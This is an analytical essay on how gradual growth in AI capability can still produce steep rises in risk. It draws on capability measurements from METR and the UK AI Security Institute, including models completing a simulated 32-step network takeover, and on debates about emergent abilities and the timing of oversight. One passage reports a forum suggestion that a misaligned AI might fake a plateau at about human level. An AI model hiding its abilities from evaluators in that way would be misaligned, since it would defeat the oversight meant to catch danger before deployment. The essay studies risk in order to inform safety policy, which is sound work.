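# Continuity of AI Capability Growth and Continuity of AI Risk

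## The difference between a capability curve and a risk curve

An AI system's capability is what it can do. Its risk is the chance that it leads to a particular harm, weighted by how bad that harm would be. Capability and risk tend to rise together, but they can rise at different rates, and their curves can have different shapes. People debating whether AI will progress gradually or suddenly often conflate the two.

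Two results from 2026 make the difference concrete. In April the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a test of a model made by the company Anthropic. One exercise simulated an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. The next best model completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview completed 22, a solid improvement and not a miraculous one. But in three of its ten attempts it also finished the whole attack, which no model had done before. For the owner of such a network, "never" had become "sometimes". (The simulated network had no active defenders, so AISI would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended one.)

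The other result comes from pure mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement of a new model, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. An open problem goes from unsolved to solved in a day, so this is about as sudden as an advance can be. Yet it did not affect anyone's networks, health or savings.

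### Risk as a function of capability

Capability must be measured on a stated scale, such as a test score or the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model completes at a given success rate. Risk is the probability of a stated harm in a stated period, multiplied by severity where severity varies. An example is the chance that an attacker with a particular model takes over a typical small company's network within a year. The claim that AI is dangerous can't be plotted because it specifies neither a harm nor a period.

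A capability curve plots capability against time. A risk curve plots risk against capability, holding three other things fixed: who has access to the model, how good the defences are, and what people intend to do with it. Write c(t) for capability at time t, and g(c) for the risk that goes with capability c. Then risk at time t is

R(t) = g(c(t))

and by the chain rule it changes at the rate

R′(t) = g′(c(t)) × c′(t).

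In words, the rate at which danger grows is the extra danger from one more unit of capability, at the current level, times the rate at which capability grows. Slow progress can therefore add a great deal of danger where g is steep, while rapid progress adds almost none where g is flat. Each harm has its own g, so a model can be on a flat stretch for one harm and a steep stretch for another.

The definition has to hold access fixed because access can change risk by itself. On 22 September 2026, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers had been issuing security patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was warning that AI-assisted attacks had climbed since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked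 rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency pointed to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models and illegal resellers of model access, and said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new. A fuller formula would make g depend on access, defences and intentions too, and R′(t) would gain a term for each. The autumn rise in attacks seems to come mostly from the access term, so plotting attacks against the best model's test score would suggest a sharp bend in g that may not exist.

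### Steps and steep slopes

If neither c nor g has a break, R cannot have one, because capability changes only slightly over a short enough time, and a small enough change in capability changes risk only slightly. So "smooth skill, sudden danger" can only mean either that g has a break or that risk rises without a break but too fast for anyone to respond.

Real breaks in g are probably uncommon. The risk to a single target can jump suddenly, for instance if an intrusion works only when the attacker finishes before a login session expires. But overall risk usually averages over many targets with different weak points, so many small jumps at different levels of skill add up to a slope. A break remains only if a large share of the targets become vulnerable at the same level of skill, as they might if they all ran the same software.

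*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes another way practical ability could jump. Several abilities may each have to be good enough before the whole works, and AI may lag in one of them, such as long-term memory. Practical ability could then jump when the last one arrives. This could happen, but only if the missing ability arrives more or less complete. If memory improves gradually from poor to adequate, practical ability also rises continuously, though perhaps very steeply.

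A steep slope needs no such special conditions. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, illustrate this with a score for a given route to catastrophe:

ρ = σ(b₀ + Σ bᵢzᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

The z's are factors such as capability, outside access and the weakness of safeguards, and the b's are weights. The function σ is a smooth S-curve from 0 to 1. The products zᵢzⱼ matter most because, with positive weights, two factors that rise together raise the total by more than the sum of their separate effects. The formula is continuous, but ρ can still go from near 0 to near 1 over a small range of inputs. Sienicki and Sienicki have not fitted the weights to data and do not treat ρ as a probability, so the formula shows that gradual changes can have steep effects but not how steep the real effects are.

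In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit illustrates the distinction with pictures of two cliffs. One is a step function, with no intermediate systems to study and no gradual rise to warn developers. The other looks the same from a distance but is continuous, so there are systems partway up it, such as an AI that has some tendency to deceive people but is bad at it. Researchers can study such a system, and a developer who tests often enough can notice the curve getting steeper and slow down or stop.

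A commenter on the post asked how a sudden jump would differ in practice from a continuous climb from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit replied that something that learns so fast would probably have had impressive predecessors, and that a quick enough system of oversight could still stop it because the developer controls how long training runs. The commenter then described a new algorithm that goes from nothing to preschooler level on its first day and to superintelligence on its second. This algorithm would have no impressive predecessors, and the developer could stop it in time only if they were watching and willing to stop. Another participant added that a misaligned AI might fake a plateau at about human level.

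The best resolution in that thread comes from another commenter, who says that a step and a slope become equivalent in practice once the transition takes less time than your "OODA loop", a military term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. This seems right, but the length of the loop depends on who is responding. A laboratory with automated tests might halt a training run within hours, and no legislature passes a law that fast, so a transition that is a slope for the laboratory can be a step for the legislature.

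### A test for sharpness

The sharpness of a rise in risk therefore depends on how the rise time compares with the response time. The rise time is how long risk takes to go from 10% to 90% of the level where it would flatten out if access, defences and intentions stayed the same. If the yearly chance of some harm would eventually settle at 40%, the rise time is how long it takes to go from 4% to 36%. The response time is how long people take to detect a change in risk, decide what to do and do it. A steep rise is a continuous increase with a rise time shorter than the response time.

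The danger threshold is the capability level around which risk climbs steeply. If risk rises evenly over the whole range of capability, there is no such threshold. OpenAI has tried to define one for hacking. A model reaches the company's "Critical" level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems with no human help. In August 2026, the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached that level. The definition describes only a capability, so the belief that danger climbs steeply around that level is a separate judgement about g.

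Suppose risk follows a simple S-curve, g(c) = L/(1 + e^(−k(c − c\*))), where c is capability, L is the final level of risk, c\* is the danger threshold and k sets the steepness. Risk passes 10% of L at c\* − (ln 9)/k and 90% at c\* + (ln 9)/k, so this rise takes about 4.4/k units of capability. If capability grows by v units a month, it takes about 4.4/(kv) months. Doubling either the speed of progress or the steepness of the risk curve halves the available time.

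AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives a realistic range for v. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. These estimates measure c on one scale. Nobody has measured the shape of g, but suppose some risk makes its climb over two doublings. The climb then takes 16 months at the slower pace and a little over 9 at the faster one. A government that needs a year to respond has enough time only at the slower pace, although g is identical in both cases. AISI cautions that its trend does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how the skill carries over to defended systems.

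Another reason to measure sharpness in time instead of reading it off a chart of g is that anyone can rescale the capability axis. Plotting task length in doublings instead of hours changes the shape of c and makes an opposite change in g, but R(t) stays the same. The choice of scale can make the same advance look small or large. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, found modest differences between that model and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on many individual skills, such as 100% against 94% on simulated network attacks and 52% against 51% on evading detection. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that on AISI's hardest simulated network, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while both Astra models, with their safeguards switched off, succeeded in every completed run.

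Each of those three models succeeded either every time or never. This suggests a second comparison that the smooth formula leaves out, between the time risk takes to climb and the time between releases. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Continuity assumptions* pointed out that nobody builds a continuum of AIs, so progress from one named model to the next is always discrete and the question is how large the steps are. If a single release raises capability by more than the width of the climb, the world goes from a model below the danger threshold to one above it, with no model in between to learn from. The gap between versions can be shorter inside a company than it appears to the public. Some weeks after receiving the first version of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer one under the same name, and it completed the 32-step attack in six attempts out of ten instead of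 three.

Sienicki and Sienicki propose a related comparison, between the interval at which consequential new capabilities are deployed and the time an adequate response takes. They note that protection may still be working when the response takes longer than that interval, since existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or the developer may hold the model back until better restrictions are ready.

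### What counts as sudden progress

"Sudden" is just as ambiguous when people apply it to capability. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) describes a step in its title and "unrelenting progress" in the line beneath it. Both descriptions can be fair, because "sudden" can mean a break in a trend, a fast rate of change, or a short time until something happens.

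A jump is a true break in a curve, or a gain that would have taken some stated length of time at the earlier pace. If task length has been doubling every 4.7 months and a new model arrives three doublings ahead, that is about 14 months of progress at once, which counts as a jump if the stated length is one year but not if it is ten. Growth can also be fast without a break, since a curve that doubles every 4.7 months for years is smooth. At that rate, a dangerous level one doubling away is less than five months away, even with no break or acceleration.

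It is hard to tell an isolated break from the start of a faster trend while it is happening. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both came in well above AISI's earlier trend, and in May AISI could not say which of the two it was seeing. The historical record is a reason to be cautious about declaring breaks. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts judges them quite rare in a curve that is already under way. It treats separately the moment when a measure first rises above zero, which happens once to every measure that starts there. The first completed network attack was such a moment.

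Combining the two shapes of capability with the two shapes of risk gives four possibilities.

| | Risk rises gradually, or hardly at all | Risk rises sharply |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability grows smoothly** | Each new model writes slightly more convincing fraudulent messages (hypothetical) | Models complete more and more steps of a simulated attack on a weakly defended network, and then the whole attack (AISI) |
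| **Capability jumps** | A model helps to solve long-open problems in pure mathematics (OpenAI) | A new kind of long-term memory suddenly lets models finish plans they used to abandon (hypothetical, after If Anyone Builds It) |

People most easily overlook the combination of smooth capability growth and a sharp rise in risk. Lermen (2026), in *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, argues that we should expect this combination, because the danger depends on whether an AI can outwit people, and that can change quickly even while intelligence increases slowly. His example from ordinary work is programming, where he says models went from somewhat useful to transformative in the nine months to November 2025. Whether nine months is sudden depends, again, on who has to respond.

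### Why parties to an agreement care

Companies and governments that want to limit dangerous AI mostly write their promises in terms of capability. Karnofsky (2024) describes the standard form, the "if-then commitment": if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment if necessary. Capability is the practical choice because people can test for it before any harm occurs. The parties are still worried about the harm, which g connects to X.

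If g is gradual, a party that goes slightly past X makes the world slightly more dangerous, and X differs little from the levels just above and below it. If g is sharp, the same small excess could cause most of the increase in risk for everyone, so each party has a strong reason of its own to stop before the increase begins, provided it knows roughly where that is. The parties also need time to check one another's models, confer and act. Several governments need longer to do this than one laboratory needs to stop a training run, so a rise in risk that the laboratory could have handled may be too steep for the agreement to handle.

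## How smoothly AI capability has grown

Most measurements of AI progress track capability, and on most long-run measures capability has risen fast without large jumps. It is less clear how reassuring this is, because some of the smoothness comes from how people build the measures.

### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention raises it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts recorded every jump of more than 10 years and called those of more than 100 years "large". It called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible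 continuation would have reached the new point.

The survey covered 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to superconductors, and found 88 jumps of more than ten years of progress, 39 of them large. The data behind many of these were patchy, and only 14 of the large jumps were robust. Ten events caused those 14, among them an early Egyptian pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and nuclear weapons. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large, robust jump. That share is a loose upper bound for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a rougher estimate of about 4 technologies in 50, and its author suspects that even this is too high.

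Two of the cases come from AI, and neither reaches the ten-year cut-off. The ratings of the best chess programs never jumped that far between 1984 and 2018. AI Impacts estimates that a jump in 2007 was equal to a little over five years of progress. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that helped start the deep learning boom, did not produce a ten-year jump in image recognition either, although that comparison rests on only two years of earlier results.

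This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a ten-year jump is almost impossible for a technology that improves as fast as modern AI. If a measure doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, so a new model would have to beat the last one by a factor of about a billion. A one-year cut-off is more useful here because, at the same pace, it requires an eightfold gain, which could happen.

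The survey may be more useful for showing how jumps happen. Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years when, in 1919, a modified bomber made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic at about four times their speed. Aircraft had been improving gradually too, but they couldn't make the crossing until their range reached about 1,600 miles, and by then they were far faster than ships. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) describes a similar pattern with the first intercontinental missile, and adds that someone watching the separate trends could plausibly have predicted that jump.

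### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon, which is AI's closest equivalent to a record of transatlantic crossings. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes on half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.) Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR checks the runs for cheating. Finally it fits an S-curve to the results, which one can write as

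P(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

Here P(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that an expert finishes in time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half. The 80% horizon is the t at which β(log₂ h − log₂ t) equals ln 4, or about 1.4. A model with h = 4 hours and β = 0.7 therefore has an 80% horizon of about one hour.

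The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. METR also warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and that its experts lack the background knowledge an employee would have.

If h doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year, so a doubling time of seven months means 3.3-fold annual growth and one of 4.2 months means 7.2-fold. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of around seven months for its original data from 2019 to 2025, and a long-run figure of 196 days, about six and a half months, for a larger set of tasks. Growth has been faster recently. Using METR's results since late 2024, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon, or 4 months if Mythos Preview is included.

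Conditions in 2025 favored a jump in AI capability. Companies were spending far more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, and some training runs were much larger than GPT-4's. Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen a reasonable case for very fast progress, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August. Progress did speed up, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days, compared with every 185 days the year before, but he saw no very large jumps.

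In 2026 the models began to exceed what the test could measure precisely. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later with about 12. Because of that result, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year was much too conservative. At the long-run pace, the rise from five hours to 12 would have taken about eight months, so it came five or six months early. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 hours to 66, so the new model may have barely improved on the old one or may have made about two years of progress at once.

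The reason is a shortage of long tasks. METR's set had 31 tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR tried to extend the range in its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

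The doubling time in METR's trend seems reliable, but the horizons themselves are less certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual experts, however, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *WeirdML Time Horizons* finds much the same with a different set of tasks. Its doubling time is 4.8 months, close to the recent figure from METR's data, but its horizon for Opus 4.6 is 38 hours, compared with 12 in METR's data.

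The disagreement about levels is much larger on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's published figures for in-house research tasks with the METR horizons predicted from the same models' scores on general benchmarks. At 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's in-house figure and 41 times Google's. Naam discusses the objection that some in-house tasks may have been impossible, which would make the models look worse than they are. Naam also finds that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

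By contrast, a METR study of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI). The two findings concern different companies and different measures, so both could be right. Even a doubling of the rate would be an acceleration rather than a discontinuity.

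### Hacking tasks

AISI uses METR's method to track hacking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, found that the length of tasks models could complete half the time grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI called its eight-month doubling time an upper bound, so growth may have been faster. The February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months is for 80% success and counts only from late 2024, when models trained to reason at length before answering appeared. Part of the fall from 8 to 4.7 months may come from leaving out the slower early years, so it doesn't mean that progress suddenly sped up that winter.

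The February trend doesn't depend on any single model, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5 months whichever one is left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both came in well above that trend, but their measurement has the same problem as METR's. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Few people have attempted those six, and for most of the full set AISI relies on experts' estimates of how long a task would take. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and also solved the sixth after AISI lifted its limit on computing effort. A perfect score shows that a model is above the top of the scale but not how far above, so the size of the jump is uncertain.

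The measured trend also depends on the limit on effort. AISI allows each model 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task. Without this limit, the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit lets AISI compare models over time, but the results understate what the models can do. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, mostly with budgets ten to a thousand times the usual ones, and found that newer models usually reach higher scores when the budget is large. With each generation, a trend line at a fixed budget may therefore fall further behind what the best models can do. If testers raise the budget partway through, their chart can show a jump caused by the larger budget rather than by better models.

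### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known claim that AI abilities appear suddenly describes how they change with computing power, not over time. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In one of their examples, versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on short sums until the score rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Wei and colleagues argued that such abilities could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. If dangerous abilities emerged in the same way, tests on current models would give no warning of them in future models.

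Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps came from the scoring. To see how, take six hypothetical models, each larger than the last, that add long numbers whose sums have ten digits. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole sum right with probability p¹⁰. The same answers then produce two very different records:

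| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Whole sums correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily from the start, but the number of perfect sums barely rises across the first three models and then surges. On a test of 100 sums, the weakest model would usually score zero, so the test would not show its small progress.

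When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's real answers to give partial credit for nearly correct sums, the jump in performance became a smooth climb. They also looked at the supposedly emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that more than 92% appeared under two scoring rules, one that demands an exact match and one that gives credit only when the model ranks the right option first. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

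The word "mirage" overstates this result. The smooth score shows that progress was visible, and perhaps predictable, but it doesn't make the harsh score wrong, because an accountant can't use a sum with one wrong digit.

Some abrupt improvements also remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) plotted test scores against training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On several tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. The pattern held with continuous scores that rise as a model puts more probability on the right answer. Loss falls smoothly, so a developer could watch a model approach the turning point, but only if they already knew the level of loss at which it occurs.

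Zhao and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting conditions. On some tasks, the copies split into those that had learned the skill and those that had not, with few in between. As the models grew, the share that had learned the skill changed continuously, though a series with only one copy at each size could show a sudden leap. If large models behave the same way, the companies that build them would see the leap but not the smooth change in the odds, because they can rarely afford to train their largest model more than once.

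### Axes, averages and releases

The time horizon can also overstate or understate a gain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. It found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little improvement, but it must improve much more to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which is also a tenfold gain. A straight line on METR's chart may hide uneven progress in underlying ability, and a jump on the chart may reflect only a small improvement.

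Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units. On a thermometer, one more degree is always the same amount of extra heat. Test scores, by contrast, can usually show which of two models is better but not by how much, so on this view there is no fact about whether capability in general is growing exponentially.

Lewis seems right about general capability, but some claims don't need equal units. Stretching an axis continuously can't create or remove a break, and it doesn't change the date on which a model first completes a given task. Measuring jumps in years, as AI Impacts does, also avoids part of the problem, although the result still depends on how one extends the old trend. The *Great Eastern*, a giant nineteenth-century steamship, was about 400 years ahead of its time if one expects ship sizes to grow exponentially, but 11 to 13 years ahead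 of the accelerating curve that best fits the Royal Navy's ships. The choice of quantity matters just as much. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in explosive power per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar.

Averaging across tasks smooths the record further. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among METR's tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. So a model can either do many individual tasks reliably or not at all, and it may go from failing to succeeding at one of them in a single release. METR's curve is smooth largely because models become able to do different tasks at different times. It is therefore less reassuring about any particular ability than about the average.

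The remaining unevenness comes from the gaps between releases. In the WeirdML data, each of the last six record-holders up to February 2026 had a horizon between 23% and 54% longer than the one before. These small steps are about what one would expect when horizons double every four or five months and a new record comes every two or three. With a four-month doubling time, if a developer released nothing for a year, the public would see an eightfold jump in horizon even if the developer's models had improved smoothly.

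## Attacks that need every step to succeed

An intruder who completes only 31 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack does not take over the network. Many harmful projects likewise fail unless every part works. A model can therefore go from almost never finishing an attack to usually finishing it by getting slightly better at each step, with no jump in any test of its separate skills.

### Multiplying the steps

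Suppose an attack has n steps, a model succeeds at each with probability p, and success at one step has no effect on the others. As with the ten-digit sums, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is then

P = pⁿ.

For 32 steps this gives:

| Success at each step | Success at all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 73% |

From the first row to the last, the success rate for a single step rises by a tenth, while the success rate for the whole attack rises about 21-fold.

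The table makes the rise look more sudden than it is, though, because going from 98% to 99% looks like a small gain but halves the failure rate, just as going from 90% to 95% does. The failure rate is therefore more useful to follow.

Let f = 1 − p be the chance of failing a step. When f is small, pⁿ is very close to e^(−nf), so halving f replaces P with its square root. An attack that works 10% of the time works 32% of the time after one halving, and 56%, 75%, 87% and 93% of the time after the next four. P is 10% when nf = ln 10, or about 2.30, and 90% when nf = ln(10/9), or about 0.105. Going from 10% to 90% therefore requires f to fall by a factor of about 22, which is about 4.45 halvings, regardless of the number of steps.

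To turn halvings into months, take the February estimate by AISI that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and suppose that step failures halve at the same pace. The climb from 10% to 90% then takes about 21 months, however long the attack is:

| Steps in the attack | Success per step when 10% of attacks work | Success per step when 90% of attacks work | Time between the two |
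|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 20 months |
| 32 | 93.1% | 99.7% | 21 months |
| 128 | 98.2% | 99.9% | 21 months |

Adding steps to an attack delays the danger but doesn't make it arrive more suddenly. An attack with four times as many steps becomes feasible two halvings later, or about nine months, and its chance of success then takes just as long to rise. A rise over 21 months is fast, but a laboratory would have plenty of time to respond, and a government that needs a year would have enough.

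This result depends on failures halving at a steady pace. If p rose instead by a fixed number of percentage points each month, the success rate of long attacks would climb much faster than that of short ones, because the whole climb for a 128-step attack happens while p rises from 98.2% to 99.9%.

### Second chances

An attacker usually gets more than one try. With 20 independent tries, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − P)²⁰. That reaches 10% when a single try works only 0.5% of the time, and 90% when a single try works 11% of the time. Going from 0.5% to 11% takes only 1.2 halvings, or just under six months. Repeated attempts therefore bring the danger forward and shorten the climb from 10% to 90% to about a quarter of the time, which extra steps could not do.

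Retrying failed steps within an attack has a similar effect. If a model detects each failed step and gets one more independent try, it fails the step only when both tries fail, which has probability f². Each halving of f then divides that probability by four, and the climb takes ten or eleven months instead of 21.

Both calculations assume that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker and that each attempt has an independent chance of success. The first assumption is wrong if a defender notices the first attempt and closes the route. The second is wrong if the model lacks a necessary skill, because its twentieth attempt will then fail for the same reason as its first.

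### Ord's half-life model

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) applied the same idea to METR's time horizons in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human expert would need for the task. On this model, the agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, equal to its 50% time horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, which is the square-root rule above in reverse.

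Ord's explanation is that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the task. He adds that the model's good fit suggests agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. In this model, halving the failure rate per step doubles the length of task an agent can complete at any given level of reliability, so the doubling time for task length can also be read as the halving time for step failures.

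METR's data support that last point. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the retitled version of METR's original paper, reports that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. However, a constant failure rate implies that the 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and METR found it was between a sixth and a quarter as long.

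In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him that agents become less likely to fail, minute for minute, as a task goes on. Hamilton used the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ).

Here S is the chance of completing a task of length t, and s sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Better models had a larger s and about the same k.

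On this curve, the success rate on a task of fixed length rises from 10% to 90% over 4.45/k doublings of s. If k is 0.6, that takes 7.4 doublings, or nearly three years at 4.7 months per doubling. The danger from long attacks would then rise more slowly than in the simple calculation.

But that figure is for a task picked at random from all tasks of a given length. The success rate of any particular attack may rise much faster, as GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many of METR's tasks suggest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length can make the failure rate appear to fall even if it is constant or rising within every task. Time-horizon curves alone therefore can't show whether the failure rate within a task is falling, constant or rising.

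Repeated runs of the same task show whether a 50% average comes from a 50% chance on each task or from a mixture of easy and impossible tasks. Zhao notes that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the model either succeeded every time or failed every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. He uses this kind of agreement to estimate k separately from the differences between tasks. For the leading models, the median estimate of 1/k was 0.39 in METR's older data and 0.52 in the newer data, so k was roughly 2 to 2.6.

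If better models raise s without changing k, those values imply that the success rate on a given task climbs from 10% to 90% in about two doublings, or 8 to 11 months, which is about half the time the simple model gives. The estimate is shaky because it rests on assumptions that can't be checked against METR's data, and in the newer data it weakens when Zhao uses only the tasks that METR timed people on. It also comes mostly from software tasks, and nobody has done the same analysis for long attacks. Still, it is a reason to treat 21 months as the slow end of the range for a single target.

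### One missing skill

So far every step has had the same chance of success. Now suppose that a model is good at 31 of the 32 steps but has almost no ability at the last kind. If it succeeds at the hard step with probability s and at each of the others with probability p, then

P = s × p³¹.

With p at 99%, there is a 73% chance that the other 31 steps all succeed. If s is zero, P is also zero, however much the easy steps improve. If s then rises to nearly one, P rises to about 73%.

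As in the earlier example of long-term memory, P rises exactly as suddenly as s, so the chain of steps adds no suddenness here. But the chain hides how close the model is to succeeding, because the success rate stays at zero however much the model improves on the other steps.

The usual partial score, the average number of steps completed, is a poor way to tell whether a model is unreliable or lacks a skill that one step requires. If each run ends at its first failure, a model that can't do step 23 but succeeds at every other step 99% of the time completes 20 steps on average and never finishes. A model that succeeds at every step 97% of the time also completes 20 steps on average, but it finishes the attack in 38% of its runs. If the first model learns step 23, its average rises to 27 steps and its completion rate rises from zero to 73%. To tell the two models apart, a tester has to look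 at where the runs stop. Failures spread across many steps suggest unreliability, while failures concentrated at one step suggest a missing skill.

McFadyen and colleagues distinguished a model's "reach", the share of tasks it solves in at least two of five runs, from its "reliability", how often it solves the tasks within its reach. On 71 short hacking exercises, newer models improved on both measures, and both gains were larger on the harder exercises.

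### The Last Ones

AISI's 32-step exercise, The Last Ones, starts after the attacker has gained access to a small, weakly defended network. AISI gave the leading models ten runs each, with up to 100 million tokens per run. The network had no active defenders, and setting off an alert carried no penalty.

| Model | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 |
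| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | not used here | 6 of 10 |

GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, also finished in three runs of ten.

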